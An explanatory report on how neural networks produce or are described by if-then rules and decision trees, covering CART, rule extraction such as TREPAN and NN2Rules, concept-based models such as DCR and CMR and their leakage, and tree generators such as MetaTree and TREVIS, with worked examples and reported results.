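# If-then rules and decision trees that neural networks write while solving problems

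## If-then rules, decision trees and how a network comes to produce them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. It can predict whether a patient is ill from their medical record, or identify a bird's species from a photograph, but it usually returns an answer without a procedure that a person could check. Researchers have tried to get such a procedure since the late 1980s. Most trained a network first and then looked for rules that described its behaviour. In a newer line of work, the network writes an explicit structure while it solves the problem, and that structure then produces the answer. The structure may be an if-then rule, a decision tree, a set of logical statements or a short program.

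An if-then rule gives a conclusion whenever its conditions hold. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input. Each case starts at the first test, called the root, and follows the branch that matches each result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example of depth two that sorts iris flowers into three species. The tree assigns flowers with petals at most 0.8 cm wide to the first species. For the rest, it tests whether petal width exceeds 1.75 cm to separate the second species from the third.

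The tests that a case passes through form its path, and every path is a rule. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about such explanations, formally describes a path from root to leaf as a conjunction of conditions, with the leaf supplying the conclusion. The iris tree therefore contains three rules, and the middle one is "if the petal is wider than 0.8 cm and at most 1.75 cm wide, then the flower belongs to the second species".

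When rules are read off a single decision tree, every case satisfies exactly one of them. In other sets of rules, two rules may fit the same case and disagree, or none may fit, so the set also needs a way to decide those cases. This problem arises when C4.5, an older program that grows decision trees, turns its trees into rules. It deletes any condition whose removal makes a rule more accurate. The rules can then overlap, so the program also has to set the order in which they apply.

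### Growing a tree from data

The standard algorithm for growing a tree is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It works on tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. CART needs a measure of how mixed a group of cases is, and the usual choice is Gini impurity. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the classes in the group, then

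Gini = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …

The result is 0 when all cases are alike. With two classes it reaches its maximum, 0.5, when half the cases belong to each.

Take ten patients, five of them ill. The impurity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose that the test "temperature above 38.5 °C" separates four ill patients from a group of one ill and five healthy. The group of four has impurity 0. The group of six has impurity (1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6), or about 0.278. CART weights each group by its share of the patients:

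4/10 × 0 + 6/10 × 0.278 = 0.167

The split has lowered the impurity from 0.5 to 0.167. A test that put three ill and two healthy patients on one side and two ill and three healthy on the other would lower it only to 0.48. CART computes the impurity for every feature and every threshold, keeps the split with the lowest value, and repeats the search inside each of the two groups. The four feverish patients need no further test. Among the other six, a blood count might single out the last ill patient, and the tree would be complete, with three leaves and a depth of two. On real data CART also stops at a depth limit or when a group becomes too small, because a tree that keeps splitting starts to fit chance patterns in the data.

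CART searches greedily, taking the best split available at each step without checking whether a poorer first split would have led to a better tree. Practical programs work this way because finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general. Greedy search does badly when features matter only in combination. Trieu and Son (2026) built an artificial dataset of this kind in *xDNN(ASP)*. Each case has ten features between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether an odd or an even number of the first three round up to 1. None of those three features alone carries any information about the label. A tree that a standard program grew from the data was right 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a neural network reached 91.9%.

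### Why a trained network is not readable as it stands

If the network has learned the pattern, one might expect to find the rule somewhere inside it. A neuron, however, only multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. Their network classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe from colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each of the five values has its own input, which is 1 if the value applies and 0 if not. One hidden neuron computes

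4 × red + 1 × yellow + 1 × small + 2 × medium + 2 × big − 5

and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. A second neuron does the same with the weights 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The network's answer is "ripe" when the two outputs add up to at least 1.

For a big red tomato, both neurons output 1, so the answer is "ripe". For a small red tomato or a yellow one of any size, both output 0. The network follows the rule "if the tomato is red and not small, then it is ripe", but no single weight corresponds to that rule. The rule results from how all the weights combine, and one finds it by going through the cases.

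Lal and Mithal automated this procedure and kept it exact, so their rules agree with the network on every possible input. They applied it to a tiny network, with hidden layers of six and three neurons, that uses nine items of census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The translation needs 12,802 rules for the "yes" answers alone, and only 553 of them apply to anyone in the training data. Some of the length comes from the method, which handles the features in a fixed order and so splits single rules into several. Still, the list is too long for anyone to read as an explanation of how the network decides.

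### From expert systems to extraction

For most of their history, if-then rules came from people. Babylonian scribes had catalogued medical prognoses in if-then form by about 650 BC, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN. MYCIN, an early expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics. Its builders stored what specialists knew as rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude there is evidence that C is true". A separate component, the inference engine, applied the rules, mostly by working backwards from a goal to the facts that would establish it. The specialists found chains of rules easy to follow and criticise, but each rule had to be worked out in meetings where Shortliffe ran a prototype to show them what their earlier rules led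 to.

Neural networks learn from examples and need no such meetings, but their training produces no rules. The first response was extraction, which means fitting rules or a tree to an already trained network to describe it. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers. They dated the first method to 1988 and found that work on extraction boomed in the 1990s, declined, and then revived as interpretability became a concern again. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, quotes Mark Craven's 1996 thesis, which defines the goal as a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior".

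Decompositional extraction methods, such as NN2Rules, read the network's weights neuron by neuron. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box, feed it inputs and learn from its outputs. The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

TREPAN grows a tree much as CART does, but the network supplies the labels, so TREPAN can get as many as it needs. An ordinary tree runs short of data towards the bottom because each split divides the cases again. TREPAN generates artificial cases that satisfy all the tests leading to the current node, has the network classify them, and considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing a split. It always expands the node where the tree could gain the most agreement with the network. It estimates this gain by multiplying the share of cases that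 reach the node by the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. Its tests can also have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

On a set of 303 heart-disease records, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases, the tree TREPAN extracted from it on 81.8%, and a tree that C4.5 built directly from the records on 71.0%. The extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the cases. On a DNA task, TREPAN's tree used 10 tests, while C4.5's used 155. So training a network first can be useful even for someone who wants only a tree.

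The share of inputs on which an extracted structure gives the same output as the network is its fidelity. Lal and Mithal measured it on four datasets, for a tree grown from the data alone and for a simplified TREPAN that learned the network's labels on the training cases but made up no new ones:

| Dataset | Fidelity of tree grown from data alone | Fidelity of simplified TREPAN tree | The same tree, only on cases the network got wrong | Rules in the exact translation |
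|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 94.1% | 94.9% | 85.5% | 12,802 |
| Contraception | 82.0% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 2,064 |
| Nursery | 98.4% | 98.4% | 87.5% | 280 |
| Cars | 93.1% | 95.1% | 38.5% | 182 |

On the income data, a tree that had no contact with the network agreed with it 94.1% of the time because both had learned from data on the same people. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a tree describes what goes on in the network. The tree also tends to disagree with the network on cases the network gets wrong, which is where someone looking for faults would most need them to agree. The figure for Cars is the most striking, but it comes from only a few test cases, because the network misclassified under 4% of them.

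Recent methods handle larger networks. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extracted rules from a language network with about 66 million weights that sorts tweets into four emotions. For each emotion, they picked the neurons in a given layer that respond most selectively to it and set a threshold for each neuron. Each condition in a rule tests whether a neuron is above its threshold. A tree-learning program then reduced the observed combinations to short rules. Rules based on the last layer classified 80.58% of test tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the network.

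That match is less surprising than it looks, because the network has done nearly all of its work by the last layer and the rules only use the result. Rules over the first layer reached 38.92%. The conditions are also about neurons, so readers can't interpret them until someone connects the neurons with words. Geng and colleagues did this by masking words and checking which rules stopped applying. The words they found for sadness identified sad tweets better than a standard emotion dictionary, but scored only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for the dictionary.

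Trieu and Son translated their networks layer by layer into a logic program. On the three-feature puzzle, the program was right 83.4% of the time, far above the tree grown from data but well below the network's 91.9%. They use "fidelity" to mean a comparison of the two accuracies. This is a looser standard than case-by-case agreement, because two models that are each right on 90% of cases may agree on only 80%.

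There are also signs of a limit to how closely an ordinary decision tree can match a deep network, even around a single case. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) takes networks of increasing depth on five datasets and compares each network's predictions around single cases with those of an ordinary tree fitted there. The agreement levelled off or fell once the networks had more than two or three hidden layers. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it can follow a curved boundary only in steps.

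### Describing an answer and producing it

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) claims that extracting rules after training always leaves a gap between the rules and the network. It proposes networks whose neurons are themselves logical operations, so that the formula can be read directly from the network. NN2Rules is an exception to the claim, since it closes the gap but needs thousands of rules to do so. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes substitutes that match a model on sampled inputs from substitutes that provably match it on every input.

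It calls the provable kind "faithful", but this report uses the word for a structure that actually produced the answer. Fidelity measures only whether outputs match, and a rule can match every output of a network that computes its answers in some other way. Intervening on the network can show whether a rule is also faithful. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines large networks for tabular data and accepts a rule as an account of a network only if the match survives an intervention that preserves just the components the rule refers to.

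An extracted tree describes a network without affecting its answers, so an error in the tree leaves those answers unchanged. Someone can use the tree instead of the network, but on the heart records this lowers accuracy from 84.5% to 81.8%. A structure that the network writes while solving a problem can determine the answer from the start. An error in it can then cause a wrong answer, and correcting the error can fix the answer.

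Systems of this kind have three working parts. The first is the vocabulary of conditions, which determines what a rule or tree can test. It may consist of the columns of a table or of concepts, which are properties with human names, such as "yellow". A network gives each concept a truth degree for the input, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the concept holds. The choice of vocabulary matters a great deal. One task in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) is to tell whether a quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has real solutions, which school algebra settles by comparing b² with 4ac. Given the ratio b²/ac as a feature, a decision tree classified every case correctly and placed a threshold near 4. A tree that can only test a, b and c one at a time has to approximate the same boundary with many small steps.

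The generator is the neural network that writes the rules or tree. It may be a small network such as the Deep Concept Reasoner, which writes a separate rule for each case, or a language model that writes a whole tree as text. In MYCIN, the specialists and engineers wrote the rules.

The executor applies the structure to the case, as MYCIN's inference engine did, and the kind of executor largely determines how much the answer depends on the structure. If the executor is a fixed program or a logic solver that receives only the structure and the values of its conditions, the answer must follow from them, although a network may still have supplied those values. A language model that reads a tree before answering also sees the whole case, so it can reach an answer without following the tree. Experiments can check whether it followed the tree, for instance by changing one of the tree's tests and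 seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

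## Networks that write a rule for each case

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues presented in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), writes a separate if-then rule for each input and computes its answer from that rule. It builds on concept bottleneck models, which score an input for a set of concepts and then predict the answer from the scores alone. A person using such a model can see, for example, that a picture was labeled "banana" after scoring high for "yellow" and low for "round".

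One number per concept often holds too little information for accurate predictions on a hard task. Later models therefore also represent each concept by an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the input. DCR's embeddings have 16 numbers per concept in one experiment and 128 in others. Embeddings make predictions more accurate, but their individual numbers have no meaning of their own, so a rule about those numbers would explain nothing.

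DCR handles the two representations in separate steps. Its generator uses the embeddings to write a rule about the named concepts. Its executor then applies the rule to the truth degrees, without access to the embeddings.

### Writing and executing a rule

For each class, such as "banana", DCR has two small networks that read the embedding of one concept at a time. The relevance network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether the concept belongs in the rule. The role network outputs a number for whether the concept appears plain (1) or negated (0). Suppose the relevance network outputs 0 for "soft" and 1 for "round" and "yellow", while the role network outputs 0 for "round" and 1 for "yellow". The rule is then "if the object is not round and is yellow, it is a banana".

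DCR selects concepts for a rule by their relevance relative to one another. By default, only concepts whose raw relevance score is above the average over all concepts get an r greater than 0.5. Users can shift this threshold with a temperature setting to favor shorter or longer rules.

To apply a rule to truth degrees, the executor needs fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to numbers between 0 and 1. Barbiero and colleagues mostly use the Gödel version. In it, "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not x" is 1 − x. If c is the truth degree of a concept, the executor first works out how far the plain or negated concept holds:

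literal = min( max(1 − p, c), max(1 − c, p) )

This equals c when p is 1, and 1 − c when p is 0. Next, the executor removes the influence of irrelevant concepts:

condition = max(1 − r, literal)

When r is 1, the literal passes through unchanged. When r is 0, the condition equals 1, which can't lower a minimum. The last step joins the conditions with "and":

answer = the smallest condition over all concepts

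Take an object with truth degrees of 0.9 for soft, 0.2 for round and 0.8 for yellow, and the rule "not round and yellow":

| Concept | Truth degree c | Relevance r | Role p | Literal | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Round | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The smallest condition value is 0.8, so the object is a banana to degree 0.8. Training can pass errors in this final number back through every step to the two networks, so they learn to write rules without being given examples.

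The networks can also output intermediate values. If the role network outputs 0.5 for "yellow", the literal is 0.5 whatever the truth degree is. A person therefore reads a rounded version of the rule DCR computes with. On the tasks Barbiero and colleagues checked, the rounded and unrounded versions of the rules they list gave different labels in at most 0.02% of cases.

### What DCR learned

On six datasets, Barbiero and colleagues compared DCR with decision trees, logistic regression and other models that received either the truth degrees or the embeddings. On most datasets they measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

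Three of the datasets are artificial. In one of them, XOR, the label depends on whether exactly one of two numbers exceeds 0.5. DCR recovered all four true rules there, and one of its apparent mistakes was a wrong label in the data.

In the Trigonometry dataset, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers. DCR's rules matched the two reference rules, "all three positive" for one class and "all three negative" for the other. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the label depends only on whether the sum of the first two numbers is positive, so an ideal rule would leave out the third. DCR's rules averaged exactly three conditions, so every rule included it. Barbiero and colleagues had set the temperature high, which favours long rules. They also attributed DCR's errors on this dataset to wrongly predicted concepts, but in all four errors they list, the first two signs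 differ, so the signs alone don't determine the label.

The best test of rule recovery is MNIST-Addition, where each input is a pair of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The model isn't told which digits the images show, so DCR had to learn both to distinguish the digits and to add them. It was right on 97.4% of cases, while four systems given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. Across 10,000 training examples, DCR wrote correct rules for all 100 possible pairs of digits and one wrong rule, 3 + 6 = 8, which it used once. A person had to match the network's numbered concepts to the digits before the rules were readable.

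Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, has no true rules to compare DCR's rules with. Many of DCR's rules for harmful molecules mention chemical groups known to be toxic, but the rules average 13.6 conditions, compared with 4.8 for a decision tree.

To measure stability, Barbiero and colleagues made small changes to inputs, kept only those that left the prediction the same, and recorded how much the explanation changed. A score of 0 means no change, and a decision tree scores 0 on every dataset because its rules are fixed. DCR also scored 0 on XOR, Trigonometry and Mutagenicity, where LIME, which explains a trained model by fitting a simple one around a single case, scored 0.98, 0.01 and 1.90. On Dot, the remaining dataset in this test, DCR scored 0.17 with a wide spread between runs, compared with 0.59 for LIME and 0.15 for a network that yields rules after training.

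### The choice of rule

If the banana's truth degrees stay the same but the role network outputs 1 for "round", the rule becomes "round and yellow". The literal for "round" is then 0.2, and the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The executor applies the rule correctly both times, so the answer changes only because the rule does.

The main objection to DCR is that its rules may only look like reasons for decisions the generator has already made. The executor is exact, but the generator is an ordinary neural network that reads embeddings nobody can interpret. If the generator has already worked out that the picture shows a banana, it can write a rule that comes out true for this picture, and if not, it can write one that comes out false. Editing the rule and checking whether the answer changes wouldn't reveal that the decision came first, because the answer does follow from the rule.

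DCR's results suggest that this happens. In Dot, each input describes two arrows, and each of the two concepts indicates whether one of the arrows points roughly along a reference direction. The label is whether the arrows point roughly the same way as each other. Two inputs can have the same concept values but different correct labels, because two arrows can both lie on the same side of a reference and still be more than 90 degrees apart.

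Yet Dot is one of the two datasets where DCR gained most over readable models that use the truth degrees, by up to about 25% in ROC AUC. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra information in the embeddings, which affect the answer only through the choice of rule. Every rule on Dot uses both concepts, so exactly one of the four possible rules is true for any pair of yes-or-no values. The generator therefore determines the answer by writing either that rule or one of the other three.

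The other large gain came on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Barbiero and colleagues trained the models on three facial attributes and tested them on a partly different set of three. Models that used truth degrees scored close to chance. DCR scored much higher, and its rules had one condition on average.

The generator can also write wrong rules when the concepts are right. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, retested DCR on digit addition, this time with labels for the digits. DCR scored 90.7%, and 94.1% when they replaced its digit predictions with the true digits. Two digits determine their sum, so the remaining errors, in about 6% of cases, must come from the rules.

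### Concept leakage

Hidden information can also reach the executor through the truth degrees. Training favours whatever scores make the final answer right, so a network might learn to score bananas 0.81 for "yellow" and lemons 0.79. Both scores are reasonable descriptions of colour, but the difference between them identifies the fruit. Researchers use the term "concept leakage" when a concept score carries information about the answer beyond what the concept's name covers.

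*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score for it that others have since taken up:

leakage = max( 0, I(score; answer) / H(answer) − I(true value; answer) / H(answer) )

Here H(answer) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the score or the concept's true value reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if the score is no more informative than the true value.

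*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. One of its datasets, PartImageNet, has only 40 concepts for 158 object classes. Even a model given the true yes-or-no value of every concept can classify only about 12% of the images correctly. Models that round their concept scores to yes or no reached 9% to 10%, while models that pass on graded scores or embeddings reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network with no concepts. All the concept models recognised the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy. Most of the graded and embedding models' performance therefore came from information that the concept names don't cover.

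Ordinary testing misses leakage because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) recommends training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores. If the second does better, the scores leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they are unrelated to the images, and then retraining the model. If the retrained model still predicts well, it must be getting its information some other way.

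Embeddings can hold more hidden information than single scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.098 for concept embedding models, which supply DCR's embeddings on most datasets, and 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck. Each score comes from a single training run. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, caution that such measurements also depend on the classifier used.

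A model can also score low when its concepts don't determine its answer. One model in *Measuring What Matters* scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats paths that bypass the concepts as a direct route for information about the answer, and DCR's generator has much the same effect.

Closing these routes can reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some models lose much of their accuracy when they can use only the concepts. *CLMN* (2025), which puts DCR's two networks into a language model, predicts that the rules alone would perform poorly because they don't make full use of the model's features.

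### Choosing from a fixed list

DCR can write a new rule for each new input, so nobody can read all its rules before putting it to use. Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules from the training data into one long formula, but they acknowledge that this formula may not match the model's exact reasoning. Debot and colleagues designed the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) to remove this problem. During training, it learns a short list of rules called the rulebook, and afterwards it only chooses from that list. Their rulebooks held at most 3 to 20 rules per class.

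CMR first scores the concepts and, in these experiments, rounds each score to yes or no. This prevents leakage through graded scores. A second network, the selector, gives each rule in the rulebook a probability. A fixed procedure then checks which rules hold for the rounded concepts and computes

answer = q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + …

where q is the selector's probability for a rule and R is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't.

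Suppose the rulebook for "banana" consists of "yellow and not round" and "yellow and round". The object from before now counts as soft, yellow and not round, so the first rule holds and the second fails. The answer is then the probability that the selector gives the first rule, which could be 0.9 or 0.1. The choice of rule still matters as much as it did in DCR. But both rules require "yellow", so CMR cannot classify an object as a banana when it has scored "yellow" as no, whatever the selector does.

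Debot and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into formal verification, which means proving that a property holds for every possible input. They write the whole rulebook as one logical formula:

banana ⇔ (s₁ and not round and yellow) or (s₂ and round and yellow)

The symbols s₁ and s₂ mean that the selector chose rule 1 or rule 2, respectively, and an added condition makes exactly one of them true. A program then searches for a combination of concepts and choices that satisfies the formula but breaks the property. If none exists, the property is proved without analysing the selector. Debot and colleagues used this method to prove that their digit model never predicts a sum while counting two different digits as present in one image.

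Some of these proofs need an extra assumption. On CelebA, the researchers verified that the model never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. Two of the three rules for wavy hair require "not bald". The third requires both "bald" and "blond hair", and the researchers set it aside by assuming that no one is both. But CMR predicts each concept separately, so it could mark both as present by mistake, and the guarantee would then fail.

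The table gives the results of the comparison with other models, averaged over three runs. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the bird photographs (CUB), where they are ROC AUC scores and random guessing would give 50.

| Task | Decision tree on concepts | DCR | CMR | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 96.7 | 90.7 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Digit addition, concepts for 0 and 1 removed | 77.6 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
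| Coloured digits, odd or even | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 49.6 | 35.7 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Birds (CUB) | 51.8 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 83.2 | 67.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

CMR comes close to the network without concepts on most tasks. It scores much higher on addition, but the network's results there varied a lot between runs. DCR's low scores should be read with some caution because Debot and colleagues ran it with rounded concepts, and with a different fuzzy logic and a much lower temperature than Barbiero and colleagues mostly used. On the bird task, DCR scored exactly 50.0 in every run, which looks more like failed training than a limit of the method.

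CMR found the true rules in tasks that have them. It recovered every rule of digit addition in all runs, and on the coloured digits it learned that colour is irrelevant. Its rulebook is fixed after training, so small changes in the input can't alter it. They might still make the selector switch rules, and Debot and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

### What the selector can still decide

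CMR's selector is a neural network, and on most tasks it reads features of the input that go beyond the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that, with three suitable rules, the selector can produce any answer, whatever the concepts are. One rule has no conditions, so it always holds. Another requires every concept to be present, and the third requires every concept to be absent. To answer "yes", the selector picks the rule without conditions. To answer "no", it picks one of the other two that fails for that input. The researchers concede that the selector would then be "a proxy for y", where y is the answer.

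Something similar happened when Debot and colleagues left CMR with only one concept for CelebA, "five o'clock shadow". For each of the three attributes it had to predict, including black hair, CMR learned one rule with no conditions, one that required the shadow and one that required its absence. The researchers agree that these rules aren't meaningful. Yet CMR's accuracy stayed high as they removed concepts, while models that could use only the concepts became much less accurate.

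As a safeguard, training favours rules that resemble the case when the correct answer is "yes". Each condition that matches the case counts as 1, each concept the rule ignores as 0.5, and each contradicted condition as 0. The training objective includes the product of these numbers. A rule chosen for bananas should therefore describe typical bananas. The safeguard doesn't apply when the correct answer is "no", so any rule that the case doesn't satisfy is acceptable.

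Its effect on the actual rulebooks is mixed. The one for restaurant reviews has several sensible rules, such as a negative verdict when the food is bad and the service isn't good. It also has a rule that gives a negative verdict without any conditions, and three rules that can never hold because they require the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at once. By choosing between the unconditional rule and the impossible ones, the selector can give either answer for any review. The unconditional rule also makes it impossible to prove that CMR never calls a review negative when, for example, the food is good.

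In the digit task with the concepts for 0 and 1 removed, the selector clearly determines the answer. The remaining concepts are the same for 3 + 0 and 3 + 1: one 3 and nothing else. CMR's rulebook therefore contains both "one 3, so the sum is 3" and "one 3, so the sum is 4". The selector has to distinguish a 0 from a 1 in the image to choose the correct rule, but the rule doesn't show this step. CMR scored 17 percentage points higher on this task than a decision tree that had only the concepts.

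Debot and colleagues also filled CMR's rulebook with rules from a decision tree and did not let it learn any others. On one of the review tasks, CMR was more accurate than the tree, and they attribute the improvement to the selector.

One way to limit the selector is to give it only the concepts as input. Debot and colleagues did this for ordinary digit addition, where the concepts are sufficient, and CMR was right on every test case after they corrected its digits. When the concepts are incomplete, this restriction would remove the information that makes CMR accurate.

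### Rules that define concepts

In DCR and CMR, a neural network produces the concept scores directly, so no rule explains why an object counts as yellow. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends CMR to a hierarchical version, H-CMR, which learns rules that define concepts by other concepts. H-CMR learns a priority for each concept and defines it using only concepts of higher priority, which prevents circular definitions. A neural network directly predicts the concepts that end up without rules. H-CMR then predicts the rest in order, using a rule that a selector chooses from each concept's list.

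They tested it on birds, digit addition, everyday photographs and an artificial dataset. It predicted concepts about as accurately as a plain neural network and two recent concept-based models. On the digit task, it learned recognisable rules of addition, such as 5 + 2 = 7. Its rulebook can be verified in the same way as CMR's.

The selectors have at least as much freedom as before, since they also read an embedding of the input. Two opposite rules, such as "banana if yellow" and "banana if not yellow", are now enough to allow any answer. For any object, exactly one of them holds, so the selector can produce either answer by picking the rule that gives it.

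The learned rules don't have to be true in general, because only the selected rule has to give the right result. One rule that H-CMR learned for birds is "the throat is black if it is not yellow". This is false for birds with white throats, so the rule works only if the selector reserves it for pictures where it gives the right result.

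## Decision trees written in one pass

DCR and CMR must run a neural network on every case, either to write a rule or to select one, and that network can determine the answer in ways the rule doesn't show. A network can instead write a single decision tree for a whole task. A fixed program then runs each case through the tree without the network. Anyone can read the complete tree before using it.

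The simplest generators of this kind produce a decision tree without revising it to correct its mistakes. They differ mainly in their input. Some take a table of cases, while a language model can write a tree from little more than the feature names.

### Learning to split from ten million trees

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers*, trained a network called MetaTree to act as a tree-growing algorithm. MetaTree is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its input is a table of up to 256 rows (cases) and 10 columns (features), along with the class of each case. The network computes a list of 768 numbers for each cell from the cell's value, its position and the class of its row. Its 12 layers then use attention to combine information from different cells along both the rows and the columns.

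MetaTree outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every cell. The column of the highest-scoring cell becomes the feature to test, and the cell's value becomes the threshold. If a patient's temperature of 38.5 °C scores highest, the tree starts by comparing temperature with 38.5 °C. The program splits the cases by this test and runs MetaTree again on each group, repeating until the tree reaches a set depth. A full tree of depth two takes three runs, and MetaTree never returns to an earlier split. Each leaf gives the most common class among the training cases that reach it.

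MetaTree learned to choose splits by imitating two algorithms, the greedy algorithm CART and GOSDT, which searches whole trees for the best balance between accuracy on the training data and the number of splits. Zhuang and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 256 cases and 10 features from 541 datasets and fitted a depth-two tree to each sample with each algorithm, which gave them 10.8 million trees. MetaTree first learned to reproduce GOSDT's splits, then learned from whichever of the two trees for each sample had done better on separate test cases.

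Neighbouring values in a column often split the cases in almost the same way, so it would be misleading to treat one cell as right and all others as wrong. If v is the correct threshold, a cell with value x in the correct column has the target score

target = exp( −(x − v)² / 2σ² )

and every cell in the other columns has the target 0. Zhuang and colleagues set σ to 0.05, after rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1. A value 0.05 away from the correct threshold then has a target of 0.61, and one 0.15 away has a target of 0.01.

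On 91 datasets kept out of its training, MetaTree's single trees of depth two came first on 72, GOSDT's on 13, and those of CART and two other greedy programs on two each. MetaTree had trained only on trees of depth two, but it also did well at greater depths. The three greedy programs together came first on only 15 datasets at depth three and 15 at depth four. These comparisons exclude GOSDT because it failed on 87% of the depth-three runs, on a machine with 125 GB of memory. Some of the 91 datasets are variants of one another, including five versions of one called RandomRBF, so they amount to fewer than 91 independent tests.

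Part of the advantage seems to come from switching between the two strategies. MetaTree's split tended to resemble whichever of CART's and GOSDT's splits worked better on new data. The correlation was 0.64, excluding samples where the two algorithms agreed or did about equally well. MetaTree also handled puzzles that greedy search fails on because two features matter only in combination. It reached 96.4% accuracy on noise-free data and 87.2% on a harder version that it had never trained on.

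Zhuang and colleagues also measured how much the trees depend on the sample. For each dataset, they had each algorithm build 100 trees and averaged the trees' outputs. The bias is the distance between this average and the true labels, and the variance is the typical distance between a single tree's output and the average. Methods that lower one often raise the other, but MetaTree had a much lower variance than CART and GOSDT and a slightly lower bias. Low variance matters to people who want to learn from the tree, because a result that changes with every sample is weak evidence of a real pattern. However, the measurement covers only the trees' outputs, and trees with quite different tests can give similar outputs.

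### Searching a space of trees

MetaTree builds a tree one test at a time. TREVIS, the system in Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti (2026), *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders*, instead represents whole trees as points in a space and searches that space for a good tree. It learns nothing from other datasets, so for each new table it starts again with 20,000 trees that have random tests and depths from one to five.

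TREVIS first turns each tree into a sequence of tokens, the units in which language models process text. It starts at the root and always finishes the left branch before it begins the right one. Each test becomes two tokens, one for the feature and one for the threshold, and each leaf becomes a marker. The iris tree from the first section would be

petal width, 0.8, leaf, petal width, 1.75, leaf, leaf

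The tree can be written without answers at its leaves, since TREVIS later gives each leaf the most common class among the training cases that reach it. TREVIS also limits thresholds to values that occur in the data, because all thresholds between two neighbouring values divide the cases in the same way. The token 0.8 would therefore become the largest petal width in the data that isn't above 0.8.

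Two transformers then learn to compress these sequences. The encoder turns a tree into a point with 60 coordinates, and the decoder rebuilds the tree from that point, token by token. During training, the system adds random noise to the points and keeps them clustered around zero. This encourages nearby points to decode to similar trees and lets the decoder produce new trees from points it has never processed. To test whether nearby points give similar trees, Fidone and colleagues decoded points along with a near and a more distant neighbour of each. The near neighbour's tree was more similar to the original point's tree 70% of the time, averaged over six datasets.

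The search looks for trees that are both accurate and small:

quality = F1 − λ × number of leaves

The F1-score, which is at most 1, combines the share of cases assigned to a class that belong to it with the share of the class's cases that the tree correctly identifies. λ is the penalty subtracted for each leaf. With λ at 0.01, a tree with an F1 of 0.85 and ten leaves has a quality of 0.75, which is lower than the 0.77 of a tree with an F1 of 0.82 and five leaves.

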